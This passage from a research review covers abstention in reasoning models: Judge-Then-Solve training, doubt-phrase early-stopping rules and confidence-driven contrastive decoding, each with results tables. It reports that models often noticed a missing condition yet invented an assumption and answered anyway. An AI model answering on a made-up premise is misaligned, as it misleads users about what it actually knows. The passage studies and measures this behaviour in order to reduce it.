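| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| – with a prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| – with Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| – with a prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| – with Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

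Without any intervention, both models still answered in about 60% of the cases where their reasoning had mentioned the missing condition. Gu and colleagues describe reasoning in which a model returned repeatedly to that condition and then made up an assumption to replace it.

Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to write a verdict of answerable or unanswerable before it starts to solve the problem, and to end its reasoning at once if the verdict is unanswerable. Extra computation cannot explain the improvement, because the average response to an incomplete problem shrank from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. Prompting the model to check first achieved much of the same effect without training. Both remedies made the models solve fewer complete problems.

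### Stopping when the doubts pile up

A decoding system can also act on these written doubts without retraining the model. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning about complete problems with reasoning about problems that had lost some information. They extracted 102 phrases of doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Their simpler rule, called Maxwise, works as follows:

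1. Collect the model's reasoning on $n$ problems that have answers.
2. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of doubt phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. Record the highest value for each problem.
3. Sort these values and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the limit.
4. On a new question, stop as soon as the density exceeds the limit.

The probability of stopping on an answerable question is then at most $\alpha$. As with conformal abstention, the new question must be exchangeable with the calibration problems. The rule needs no examples of unanswerable questions.

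Their other rule uses the average gap $\mu$ between doubt phrases on answerable problems, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of those gaps. If $N_t$ phrases have appeared in $t$ tokens, the test statistic is

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

If both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are 100 tokens, about 10 phrases should appear in the first 1,000 tokens. With 18 phrases, $Z$ is 2.53. For an $\alpha$ of 5% and eight checks, the limit is about 2.49, so the system stops. This rule relies on an approximation and has no exact guarantee.

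Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on one set of school mathematics problems and tested 12 reasoning models on four other collections. The table compares Maxwise with the same procedure using an entropy score instead of doubt phrases:

| Problem set | Abstention without a rule | Incomplete problems stopped, phrases / entropy | Answerable problems stopped, phrases / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
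| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 70.9% / 44.9% | 5.4% / 4.8% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 48.7% / 15.3% | 5.5% / 1.3% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 73.4% / 55.5% | 3.2% / 19.4% |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.5% | 75.3% / 15.3% | 2.6% / 2.6% |

On the MMLU problems, both signals stopped the same share of answerable questions, but the phrases caught five times as many incomplete ones. This makes sense, since a model can assign a high probability to its next word even while writing that a price is missing from the problem. Maxwise did worst on UMWP, where many models finished reasoning before the first check at 250 tokens. On incomplete problems it saved between 41% and 70% of the tokens.

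After stopping, the system must still reply "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing detail. The method also depends on the model putting its doubts into words and the service letting the system read them. All the phrases came from mathematics problems with missing information, so the tests on mathematics do not show whether the same phrases appear when the question is complete but the model lacks the fact, such as an obscure person's birthday.

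### Contrast only at the unsure steps

Other work uses low confidence during reasoning to change the next word rather than to stop. *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence-driven contrastive decoding, which compares the model's confidence at each step with a window of recent steps. At the least confident steps, it subtracts a reference prediction. The same model makes this prediction from a copy of its own reasoning in which meaningless placeholders replace the words it was most confident about.

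With Qwen3 8B, average accuracy over eight runs changed as follows on four sets of competition problems:

| Problem set | Sampling | With contrast at unsure steps |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| BRUMO 2025 | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.6% | 47.9% |

Tang and colleagues chose the limits using AIME 2025 and kept them for the other three sets, so tuning to the test questions cannot explain all the gains. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 5-point difference there is 1.5 problems per run.

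The method adds no new evidence, and its gains may come less from the contrast than from reduced randomness. As in the image tests, subtracting a flatter prediction can act like lowering the temperature, and the baseline here was random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The Greedy-Threshold rule, which needs no reference prediction, also improved another model's accuracy on AIME 2024. Testing that rule on the same Qwen models would show what the subtraction adds.

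Every problem in these tests had an answer, so the tests did not measure abstention. On the AIME problems, the method also shortened the reasoning and led the model to use fewer words that signal further thought. If it did the same on an incomplete problem, it could remove the written doubts that early stopping relies on.
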